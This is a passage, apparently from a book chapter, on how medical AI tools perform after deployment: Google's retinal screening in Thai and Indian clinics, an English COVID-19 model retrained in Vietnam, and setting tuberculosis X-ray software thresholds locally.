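Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry aims to screen 60% of these patients every year. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before the software arrived. A nurse looked at each retinal photograph and sent it to an eye doctor, usually in another town. She emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks,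 and results typically came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually had a reply within days. Most nurses felt able to tell whether there was any retinopathy, but not how severe it was, and one said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

### Accuracy on readable photographs

The system is a scoring model of the kind described earlier. Google developed it with more than 130,000 images from EyePACS, an American collection, and three further sets from Indian hospitals, so its training data did not come only from a rich country. Brant and colleagues list the main tests of it, including their own:

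| Country and year | Photographs | Condition to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | Stored | Referable retinopathy | 90.3% or 97.5% | 98.1% or 93.4% |
| France, 2016 | Stored | Referable retinopathy | 87.0% or 96.1% | 98.5% or 93.9% |
| Thailand, 2019 | Stored | Moderate or worse | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| India, 2019 | New patients | Moderate or worse | 88.9–93.0% | 92.2–97.8% |
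| Thailand, 2022 | New patients | Sight-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, 2025 | Sample from routine use | Sight-threatening | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The paired figures for 2016 come from two threshold settings, and the Indian ranges for 2019 cover two groups of patients and two versions of the model. "Sight-threatening" means severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema. Small differences between rows mean little because the tests looked for different conditions, but there is no sign of a sharp drop in performance in Thailand or India. Price expected contextual bias to have almost no effect on retinal images, and these results support him on the grading itself.

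The first Thai test used photographs from the national screening programme. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) compared the software with the programme's own graders, using the grades of an international panel of specialists as the correct answers. The software missed fewer patients who needed referral but raised slightly more false alarms. All 25,326 photographs in the analysis were gradable, so the result does not show how often a busy clinic can produce a usable photograph.

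### Eleven clinics

Beede and her colleagues at Google visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months. They interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients, while other researchers measured the software's accuracy. Interviews and observation can't establish how many grades are wrong, but they can show why a clinic benefits less from the software than its accuracy suggests. The findings are also somewhat more credible because Google staff were reporting problems with a Google product.

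The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject any below a set standard, so that it would not grade unclear images. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A later article in the trade journal Retinal Physician, *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, gives a range of 8% to 39% for Thailand. The rate presumably varied because conditions differed between clinics.

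Light matters because the camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which shrinks in a bright room. Eye drops can widen it, but they take time to work and blur the patient's vision for hours afterwards. The type of camera also matters. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) cites a drop of about 20% in the proportion of gradable images when field workers use handheld cameras on undilated pupils. In India, Google's system could not grade 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest this is because older people more often have cloudy lenses or pupils that do not open fully.

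At first, every patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye and the trip was unnecessary. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing the photograph to get the software to accept it, but this did not always produce a grade.

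The Thai nurses' complaint that the software rejected usable photographs was probably justified fairly often. Nobody reported testing the nurses' readings, and their confidence that they could recognise a healthy retina does not show that they could. But in a sample of 4,537 photographs from India, the software could not grade 947 for retinopathy, whereas American eye doctors could not grade 596. The doctors could therefore read at least 351 (37%) of the photographs the software rejected, though the nurses might not have read them as well.

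Accepting more photographs would carry some risk, because a dark patch can hide the damage the nurse is looking for, and she may not notice what is missing. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set a strict quality standard to protect the accuracy of the grades, and that each institution could in principle change it. A strict standard makes the published accuracy look better but sends more healthy people to hospital. Loosening it would send fewer of them, but would make the accuracy look worse and might miss disease.

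The rejections also disappointed several nurses who had hoped to use the software's grades as evidence when doctors dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one told the researchers. These nurses already trusted their own judgment and wanted the software's grades to convince other people too. If the software rejected the photograph, the nurse had no grade to show the doctor, and under the original rules she could not act on her own reading either.

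According to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Google's team then had eye specialists review rejected photographs together with the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but a large share of the photographs again depended on the scarce specialists whose work the software was supposed to reduce. The team considered training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases. This would be cheaper, but the team would first have to test how well nurses read such photographs.

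Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who runs a company that makes a competing system, told MIT Technology Review that doctors often disagree with each other and that this is fine. He thinks an AI system should be part of a process in which people discuss uncertainty rather than simply reject it. When a photograph is rejected, a specialist's review provides that discussion, but an automatic referral does not, because the patient has to travel whatever the nurse thinks.

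Slow internet connections were another problem. The software ran on remote computers, so clinics had to upload each photograph before it could be graded. This was supposed to take less than ten minutes, but one nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. at a clinic that screened only ten people in the first two hours. The system saved time in clinics where it worked well. Beede said that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with it.

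### The national programme

The largest test in Thai clinics ran from December 2018 to March 2020 at nine primary care sites. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included 7,651 patients in the analysis. The software gave its grade and advice on the spot, and a regional retina specialist also read every photograph as a safeguard. A separate panel of retina specialists decided the right answer. For sight-threatening disease, the results were:

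| | Software | Regional retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 91.4% (87.1–95.0) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 95.4% (94.1–96.7) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7) |
| Overall accuracy (95% confidence interval) | 94.7% (93.0–96.2) | 93.5% (91.7–95.0) |

The software's higher sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, and it did not come with more false alarms. Watson for Oncology lacked this kind of local validation.

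Staff in the study referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for reasons that included ungradable photographs and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy and macular oedema. The researchers excluded people already diagnosed with serious eye disease and people whose eyes could not be photographed at all.

Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, accepted the accuracy results but called the wider advantages "implied but unproven". They noted that faster advice might make patients more likely to attend a referral and the software might free graders for other work, but the Thai study had measured neither. The specialists who double-checked the photographs were also better qualified than the programme's usual graders, so a cheaper arrangement might perform worse. Hospitals might also have no appointments for the extra patients. The study had no comparison group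 screened in the old way, so it could not show whether more people received treatment.

### How accurate grading can still help few patients

The interviews and the accuracy results are compatible because they concern different stages of screening. Sensitivity measures how often the software detects disease in the eyes it grades. A patient with the disease benefits only if she also comes to be screened, gets a referral and sees someone who can treat her.

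Suppose that 1,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have sight-threatening disease, close to the share in the Indian sample. The software has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but it cannot grade the photographs of one patient in five, whether or not they have the disease. The clinic refers everyone the software flags and everyone it cannot grade.

| | With disease | Without disease | Total |
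|---|---|---|---|
| Graded and flagged | 72 | 36 | 108 |
| Not gradable, so referred | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Graded and not flagged | 8 | 684 | 692 |
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Two thirds of the patients the software flags have the disease, but only 92 (30%) of the 308 people referred to hospital have it. Most of the healthy people the clinic refers are sent because of a bad photograph, not a wrong grade. If specialists could first read 40% of the rejected photographs remotely, and read them correctly, 72 healthy people would avoid the journey. The clinic would then refer 236 people, 39% of whom would have the disease.

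Many referred patients never go. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) describes a randomised trial in Rwanda, in which 275 patients needed a referral. Among those who heard the software's result immediately, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. A larger trial in Tanzania, with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, found a wider gap. According to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), 35.9% of patients with referable disease attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, and 18.2% after standard screening. Neither trial took place in Thailand, where attendance may be better, but their rates show what missed visits would do to the 92 diseased patients in the example:

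| Attendance as in | Share who attend | Diseased patients who see a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, immediate result | 51.5% | 47 |
| Rwanda, delayed result | 39.6% | 36 |
| Tanzania, AI-supported screening | 35.9% | 33 |
| Tanzania, standard screening | 18.2% | 17 |

At the Tanzanian rate for AI-supported screening, 33 of the clinic's 100 diseased patients would reach a specialist, even though the software's sensitivity is still 90%. The real number might be lower, because patients whose photographs failed have not been told that anything is wrong and have less reason to travel.

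The example also suggests that the software may help patients more by giving an immediate answer than by giving a slightly more accurate one. Raising sensitivity from the Thai specialists' 84.8% to the software's 91.4% would flag about five more of the 80 diseased patients with gradable photographs, and at Tanzanian attendance about two of those five would see a specialist. Raising attendance from 18.2% to 35.9% would bring 16 more to a specialist. If the immediate answer is the main benefit, slow connections and rejected photographs are especially damaging because they take it away.

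Some people with diabetes do not come for screening. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a screening rate of 39.3% in low- and middle-income countries, against 66.9% in rich ones. If the lower rate applied to the people with sight-threatening disease in the example, only about 13 in 100 of them would reach a specialist. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate for Thailand, because it combines data from different countries.

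### Deployment in India and Thailand

India has the better published record of routine use. Google's system had screened more than 600,000 people in the southern state of Tamil Nadu when Brant and colleagues reported on it in 2025. Their sample of 4,537 photographs came from 45 sites, and 38% of the patients came from rural sites. Staff tried up to three times to photograph each eye without drops, and widened the pupils only if every photograph failed. Even so, the software could not grade 20.9% of the sampled photographs. The sample included only one photograph per patient, so the share of people who went home without any grade may have been different.

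Among gradable photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative retinopathy. It graded four such cases as moderate, which also leads to a referral, so it missed none of these patients altogether. For all sight-threatening disease, including macular oedema, 3.7% of patients would have gone without a referral. Only about half of the people it placed in the severe or proliferative group belonged there, as expected when just 3.7% of patients have disease that advanced.

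These results are good, but they probably overstate the software's performance somewhat. The researchers kept only photographs on which all three human graders reached a consensus, which may have removed some of the hardest ones. Many of the researchers worked for Google, but they checked the product after years of use and published the share of photographs it could not grade, which few developers do. A clinic considering the software can use that figure to plan referrals.

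Brant and colleagues estimate that the system has led to referrals for at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019. They reached this number by applying the rate in their sample to everyone screened. The estimate does not show how many of these people went to hospital, received treatment or kept their sight.

By March 2026, Google was reporting more than one million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia. Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, give this total without breaking it down by country. They say patients can get a result in as little as two minutes.

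Thailand's plans for AI retinal screening now extend beyond Google's system. In November 2026, the health ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer that includes support for AI retinal screening, with the aim of expanding it from two million people to four million, according to a press notice on the Thai news site Sanook, *Health ministry and Bayer push AI screening for retinal disease* (2026, in Thai). The notice does not name Google. A Taiwanese competitor, Acer Medical (2026), announced in May that Thai regulators had approved its retinal software and that it had won a public telemedicine project covering five hospitals in Phuket. Accuracy figures for Google's model do not apply to other products, so each product needs its own test on photographs from Thai clinics.

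Developers can also design a model for poor conditions from the start. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* (2023) describes a model trained on photographs of 16,247 eyes. Field workers without technical training took the photographs at 20 sites in India, using handheld cameras and no eye drops. The model reached a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 96.0% in cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back part of their own data for testing. These results are weaker evidence of how the model would perform at a new site than a trial there would be.

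The trials in Rwanda and Tanzania measured attendance, which is closer to what patients need than accuracy is, but doesn't show whether they received treatment or kept their sight. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026) notes that economic studies generally find AI screening cost-effective, but that their models lack real-world data on how many people come for screening and follow-up.

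## Fitting a model to local patients in Vietnam and in tuberculosis screening

Google's retinal software graded photographs from Thailand accurately without retraining. A model that works from blood tests and vital signs can lose much more accuracy when it moves to a new hospital, because hospitals differ in the tests they run and the patients they admit. The new hospital can use the model as it is, adjust its threshold, recalibrate its scores or retrain it on data from local patients. Researchers retrained a COVID-19 model from England on data from patients in Vietnam. Tuberculosis programmes more often have to choose a threshold, because they buy software that scores chest X-rays and cannot retrain it themselves.

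### An English COVID-19 model in two Vietnamese hospitals

Early in the pandemic, English hospitals waited hours for a laboratory to confirm which patients had COVID-19. Researchers in Oxford built a model that estimated the chance of infection from routine blood tests and vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate. At one Oxford hospital, its results were typically available almost seven hours before the laboratory's. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, tested models of this kind at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City and the National Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Hanoi. According to *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, the plan in Ho Chi Minh City was to isolate likely cases while awaiting laboratory results, which would protect vulnerable patients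 and staff.

The researchers trained the models on Oxford patients. Their data covered 701 patients with confirmed COVID-19 and 114,957 who had come to hospital before the pandemic and so could not have had it. They matched each infected patient with 20 uninfected patients of similar age, then tested the models on other patients in both countries.

The English hospitals recorded 25 variables that the models could use, but the Vietnamese registry had only 14 of them. These were five vital signs, four basic blood counts, four measures of salts and kidney function, and bilirubin, a liver test. The 11 missing variables included C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, and separate counts of each type of white blood cell. Counts of two of those cell types had strongly influenced the predictions of earlier English models. The researchers therefore trained one set of models on all 25 variables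 and another on the 14 shared ones.

They measured performance mainly by AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Hospital group | Patients | With COVID-19 | AUROC, 25 variables | AUROC, 14 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (second wave) | 22,857 | 8.8% | 0.854–0.877 | 0.784–0.803 |
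| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 5.3% | 0.832–0.877 | 0.812–0.817 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 4.3% | 0.846–0.860 | 0.757–0.776 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 12.2% | 0.875–0.905 | 0.773–0.804 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 1,820 | 74.7% | not available | 0.577 |
| Hanoi | 1,611 | 65.4% | not available | 0.515 |

The English ranges cover three types of model, and the Vietnamese figures are for a neural network, the type that did best in Vietnam. Removing 11 variables lowered the AUROC in England by at most about 0.10, while moving the 14-variable model to Vietnam lowered it by about 0.2 or more, so the missing tests explain only part of the failure. In Hanoi, the model's performance was indistinguishable from guessing.

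Sensitivity alone would not have revealed this failure. The researchers had set the threshold to catch about 85% of infected patients, and in Ho Chi Minh City the model caught 90.8%. But it also flagged 86.1% of the patients who did not have COVID-19. At these rates, it would flag about 1,631 of the 1,820 patients. A flagged patient had a 76% chance of having COVID-19, compared with 75% for the group as a whole. Of the roughly 189 patients it would clear, about 125 would be infected.

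Identifying COVID-19 was harder in Vietnam because the patients differed from those in England. The English data covered everyone admitted through an emergency department, so the patients without COVID-19 included people with broken legs. The Vietnamese data came from intensive care units in infectious disease hospitals, where most patients without COVID-19 had another serious infection. Yang and colleagues point out that COVID-19 is harder to distinguish from bacterial pneumonia than from a fracture. Signs of infection that had separated patients with COVID-19 from those without it in England were common to both groups in Vietnam.

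Some of the data were also wrong. The lowest haemoglobin value in the Vietnamese records was 11 grams per litre, which almost no living patient has. Someone had probably entered it in the wrong unit, since 11 grams per decilitre is ordinary. The researchers kept such values because they wanted to test the models on real records. Before using the model, a hospital could easily catch many of these errors by comparing the range of each variable with its range in the training data.

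### What retraining added

The researchers first tried to fill in the missing variables. For each Vietnamese patient, they found the English patients most similar on the 14 shared variables and blended those patients' results to estimate the other 11. The AUROC rose by only about 0.01 at each hospital, and in Hanoi the rise could have been due to chance. The small gain is unsurprising, because the estimates came from measurements the model already had. They could not provide a Vietnamese patient's actual C-reactive protein level, and they were accurate only if the relationships between tests were the same as in England.

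Transfer learning worked better. This method continues a model's training on new data instead of starting again. The model here was a small neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network multiplies a patient's measurements by one set of weights, adds up the results, applies a second set of weights to those sums, and turns the final total into a probability.

Ordinary training starts with random weights. A program feeds the network data from a patient with a confirmed diagnosis, compares the network's probability with that diagnosis, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over many patients until the errors stop shrinking. In transfer learning, training starts with the weights learned in England and continues with Vietnamese patients. The network may already contain useful patterns, such as which combinations of blood counts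 suggest a viral infection, so it needs fewer local patients than a new network would.

The changes to the network's weights have to be small, so that training on new patients does not erase what the network learned from the old ones. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, therefore used a very low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each weight moves. With a larger network, developers can also keep some layers of weights fixed and retrain the others.

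For the move to Vietnam, the researchers took the earliest 40% of patients at each hospital. They retrained the network on half of these patients and used the other half to choose a new threshold. That left only about 364 patients for retraining in Ho Chi Minh City and 322 in Hanoi. They tested the result on the later 60% of patients at that hospital and on all the patients at the other one. For comparison, they also trained new networks from scratch on the same small groups. The AUROCs with 14 variables, except where the table notes otherwise, were:

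| Model | Tested in Ho Chi Minh City | Tested in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| English, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| English, with 11 missing variables estimated | 0.590 | 0.522 |
| New, trained in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| New, trained in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| English, retrained in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| English, retrained in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |

Most of the improvement came from the data from local patients, not from the English model. In Ho Chi Minh City, a new network trained on a few hundred local patients achieved about two thirds of the gain, and the rest came from starting with the English weights. In Hanoi, the retrained English network did no better than the new one. Combining retraining with estimating the missing variables raised the AUROC by another 0.01 to 0.03, which could again have been due to chance.

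Even the best of these models would be a poor guide to who should be isolated. After retraining, specificity was between about 33% and 42%, so the model still flagged roughly six in ten patients without COVID-19. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a prediction in intensive care may be redundant, because Vietnamese doctors usually know the diagnosis by then. Retraining could not solve this problem, but they propose using the model when patients first arrive at hospital. Those patients are much more varied than the ones in intensive care, so the hospital would have to validate the model again on this group.

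In the earlier English study, Yang and colleagues moved models between four hospital groups that were more alike. Models used unchanged in Portsmouth caught an average of 67.2% of infected patients. This rose to 79.2% with a new threshold and 80.1% with retraining. Retraining raised the average AUROC from 0.869 to 0.889. A new threshold was almost enough in Portsmouth because the models still ranked most infected patients above most uninfected ones. They did not do so in Hanoi, so a new threshold there could only have reduced missed cases by adding false alarms.

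To move a model's threshold, a hospital needs only the model's scores and some local patients with confirmed diagnoses. To retrain the model, it also needs the network's design and weights, which a company may not want to release. Using the model unchanged requires no local cases, so it is the only option on the first day of an epidemic. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with the unchanged model and adjusting it as local cases accumulate.

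Transfer learning can work very well when the task stays the same. *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings* (2022) describes a model that identifies which standard view of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. Researchers trained it on Spanish images and retrained it on small samples from five African countries, after which its AUROC was above 0.98 in all five. Without retraining, it had already reached 0.995 in Uganda and 0.976 in Ghana. A fetal head looks much the same in Spain and Ghana, whereas the COVID-19 task was in effect different in the English and Vietnamese hospitals.

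### Correcting the probabilities

A model can rank patients well at a new hospital and still have a useless threshold there. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested two models developed on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health on a second American collection, CheXpert, and a Vietnamese one. One model's average AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on the Vietnamese images, perhaps because specialists had labelled them more carefully. But on CheXpert, the same model's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, even though its AUROC for that finding was above 0.82. Patients with fluid still tended to score higher than patients without it, but almost all scored below the threshold.

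Training on local images might do little to improve how well a model ranks X-rays. *Classifying abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning* reports an AUROC of 0.897 for a model trained on Vietnamese images, close to the American model's 0.893. The comparison is only a rough one, because one model separated normal from abnormal X-rays and the other detected ten specific findings.

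Thresholds often fail because the model's probabilities no longer match how common the disease is. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 20% risk have the disease. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks to restore this agreement, usually with the formula:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

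Here p is the model's original probability and p′ is the corrected one. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so logit(p) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. The number a raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk. A b above 1 spreads the predictions out, and a b below 1 pulls them together, which suits a model whose predictions are too extreme for the new patients. A statistician finds a and b by fitting the formula to data from local patients whose true diagnosis is known. If a is 0 and b is 1, the model needs no correction.

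Local prevalence is enough to work out the correction if nothing else differs between the two places. In that case b is 1, and a is the logit of the new prevalence minus the logit of the old one. Suppose a model comes from a population where 10% of people had the disease, and a clinic uses it where 2% have it:

a = logit(0.02) − logit(0.10) = −3.89 − (−2.20) = −1.69

If the model gives a patient a 20% risk, her logit is −1.39. Adding the correction of −1.69 gives −3.08, which is a risk of about 4.4%. The odds of disease were 1 to 9 at the old prevalence and are 1 to 49 at the new one, so the correction divides every patient's odds by about 5.4. A clinic that skipped the correction and tested everyone with a predicted risk of 5% or more would test people whose real risk was as low as about 1%.

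This shortcut assumes that people with the disease get the same range of scores in the new place as in the old one, and that people without it do too. It fails if patients in the new place seek care earlier, when the disease is less visible, or if many people there without the disease have another condition that raises their scores. In either case, the clinic has to estimate a and b from its own patients.

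Recalibration keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it cannot improve the AUROC. It could have corrected the COVID-19 model's average prediction in Ho Chi Minh City. But the model barely distinguished infected patients from uninfected ones, so most patients would have received a probability close to the hospital's overall rate of 75%, which the doctors could have known without a model.

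### One tuberculosis threshold for different patients

Tuberculosis software scores a chest X-ray, usually from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. People who score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a test such as Xpert, which detects the genetic material of the tuberculosis bacterium. The score measures how much the image resembles tuberculosis, so a score of 36 does not mean a 36% chance of disease. A programme can find out how often people with a given score have tuberculosis only by testing people who received that score.

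In 2021, WHO conditionally recommended that programmes may use such software instead of a human reader for people aged 15 and over, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, its experts considered three products and found that accuracy varied between places for both the software and human readers. The two sets of results overlapped so much that the experts saw little difference between them. They also thought the comparison might underrate the software, because the people who read X-rays in many clinics have less training than the readers in the studies.

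WHO left the threshold to the user and distinguished two uses of the software. In screening, a programme X-rays people who have not sought care, and typically fewer than 5% have tuberculosis. In triage, a clinic X-rays people who have come with symptoms or risk factors, and typically 10–20% have it. Screening also finds people at an earlier stage, with fainter signs on the X-ray. A threshold that detects 90% of cases in triage may therefore detect a smaller share in screening, so correcting for prevalence alone would not be enough.

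Qin, Sander and colleagues, in *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection*, found that the same cutoff performed differently at each site. In the largest recent comparison, *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026) tested seven products on 3,901 adults with a cough in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. The minimum target for a triage test is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. When each product's threshold was set to give 90% sensitivity overall, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%, and three products (CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR) met the target. In an earlier evaluation of five products on 23,954 X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh, only CAD4TB and qXR met it.

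Separate thresholds for different groups brought Worodria and colleagues' results closer to the target, except for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over, and people who had had tuberculosis before. In an earlier analysis of almost the same patients, CAD4TB, the most accurate product, had a sensitivity of 80% in Tanzania and up to 95.5% elsewhere with one threshold for everyone. Raising sensitivity to 90% in Tanzania required a lower threshold, which reduced specificity to 47.6%. Three quarters of the Tanzanian patients with tuberculosis had relatively few bacteria in their sputum, so their X-rays may have shown less damage.

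A similar problem arises when screening people with HIV. Their weakened immune systems often produce less of the lung damage that shows on an X-ray, so some who have tuberculosis get low scores. A clinic can lower the threshold to catch them, but it will then flag many people without the disease. With CAD4TB, reaching 90% sensitivity in people with HIV reduced specificity to 46%, so 54 of every 100 without tuberculosis would need a sputum test.

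Earlier tuberculosis can instead raise the scores of people who have recovered, because it can leave scars that look like active disease. A higher threshold would spare some of them a test but would miss some people whose disease had returned. Even with a threshold chosen for this group, specificity was only 58.2% at 90% sensitivity. Older people are more likely to have scars or other lung conditions, which probably explains why a separate threshold did not solve the problem for them either.

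These limits come partly from the X-ray itself. Scott et al. (2025) note that chest X-rays have low specificity for tuberculosis where HIV and earlier tuberculosis are common, so a radiologist would face the same difficulty. Changing the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but if sick and healthy people in a group have similar scores, every threshold produces many of one or the other.

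A country's HIV rate is not enough to predict how well CAD4TB will work there. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* describes a study in Karachi, Pakistan, where 99.5% of participants did not have HIV. In that study, an older version of the software had a sensitivity of about 93% and a specificity of 69%. In Lesotho and South Africa, where 48% of participants had HIV, a newer version had a specificity of 68.2% at 90% sensitivity. Improvements in the software may have offset the greater difficulty of screening these patients. Average accuracy can also look acceptable even when the software is much less accurate for the half of patients with HIV than for the other half.

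WHO (2025) kept its recommendation unchanged in a later guideline. In June 2025 it also approved six products, according to a copy of the announcement from EATG, a European HIV patient group (*WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025). The accompanying policy statement, WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), includes an independent evaluation by the diagnostics organisation FIND, with separate results for community screening and use in health facilities. Approval helps a programme choose a product, but the programme must still choose the threshold.

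### Choosing a threshold when tests are limited

Many programmes can't choose a threshold by sensitivity alone, because they have a fixed number of sputum tests. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people a month, of whom 50 have tuberculosis, and local data give these results for three thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Tests needed | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
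| Low | 96% | 60% | 428 | 48 | 2 |
| Middle | 90% | 74% | 292 | 45 | 5 |
| High | 80% | 84% | 192 | 40 | 10 |

With 300 tests a month, the programme should choose the middle threshold. With 200, it has to choose the high one and miss twice as many cases. Going from the high threshold to the middle one takes 100 more tests and finds five more cases, or one for every 20 tests. Going from the middle to the low one takes another 136 tests and finds three more cases, or about one for every 45 tests. The programme might find more cases by screening more people instead of lowering the threshold that far.

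Almost all the tests go to people without the disease, so the number of tests depends little on the number of cases. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had tuberculosis, the middle threshold would still require about 266 tests but would find nine cases instead of 45.

A programme that does not know the sensitivity at each threshold can still stay within its supply of tests. It runs the software on a sample of recent local X-rays, ranks the scores, and sets the threshold so that the number of people above it matches the number of tests. If it also tests people with symptoms whatever their score, it has to set aside tests for them first.

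*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières did something similar in Tondo, a poor and crowded district of Manila. Its staff screened people using an X-ray machine on a truck. Before they had the CAD4TB software, radiologists on site referred about 35% of people for an Xpert test. Staff ran the software on X-rays from that period and chose a threshold of 25, which would have referred the same share. Two weeks after they began using it, the software was referring 37.5%, so they raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, it was referring 32.6%, and 4.9% of everyone screened had a positive Xpert test. After reviewing the figures with health workers and officials, the programme raised the threshold to 32. Referrals fell below 25%, and the share of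 everyone screened who had a positive test fell to 4.2%.

The method needs little statistical skill, and matching the radiologists' referral rate probably made the software easier for staff to accept. But the method has the same weakness as the studies that measured how often Watson for Oncology agreed with local doctors. The software and the radiologists could each refer 35% of people but choose different people, so an equal referral rate does not show equal sensitivity.

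The effect of the last change, a higher threshold, is also uncertain. For every 1,000 people screened, the programme referred at least 76 fewer and found about seven fewer cases, or roughly one fewer case for every 11 fewer referrals. If the higher threshold caused the whole difference, the programme missed many cases for the number of referrals it avoided, compared with its overall yield. But the people screened in the later months may also have had less tuberculosis. The programme could not tell which, because people with low scores and no symptoms did not get a sputum test. This matters in the Philippines, where a national survey in 2016 found that 26% of people with tuberculosis had no symptoms.

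A programme may also want different thresholds for different purposes. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's tuberculosis software on 1,978 adults in Zambia at two thresholds, one that favoured sensitivity and one intended to resemble radiologists' decisions. The more sensitive threshold suits a programme with plenty of sputum tests. The other may suit a programme that wants the software to replace a radiologist without giving the laboratory more work.

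### What a local check requires

To measure sensitivity, a programme needs test results for enough people with the disease, whether or not the software flagged them. For a sensitivity s measured in n people with the disease, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √[s × (1 − s) ÷ n]

If the sensitivity is about 90%, a margin of five percentage points requires about 140 people with the disease. The number of people the programme has to X-ray and test depends on how common the disease is:

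| Share with tuberculosis | People to X-ray and test |
|---|---|
| 20% | 700 |
| 5% | 2,800 |
| 2% | 7,000 |
| 1% | 14,000 |

A clinic for people with symptoms can find 140 cases much sooner than a screening programme can, but its threshold may not suit people without symptoms. Setting a separate threshold for people with HIV requires about 140 cases in that group as well. For the COVID-19 model in Vietnam, uninfected patients were scarcer than infected ones. If the share of infected patients had stayed constant, only about 92 of the 364 patients used to choose the threshold in Ho Chi Minh City would have been uninfected, and the margin of error for specificity would have been about ten percentage points.

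A programme can reduce the cost by testing everyone above the threshold and a random tenth of those below it. With the middle threshold in the earlier example, it would test 292 people above the threshold each month, plus about 71 of the 708 below it. Each case found among those 71 would represent about ten missed cases, so one month would give only a rough estimate of how many people the programme was missing, but a year of results would give a useful measure.

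WHO's tropical disease research programme publishes a toolkit for choosing thresholds locally. Carnimeo and colleagues consider its method the most rigorous but say it requires a full research study, which some programmes lack the time, money and skills to carry out. Even the simpler method used in Manila needed trained people. A radiologist and a radiographer trained with the manufacturer in the Netherlands, then spent three weeks in Tondo teaching the staff. Someone also had to record scores and test results together and review them regularly.

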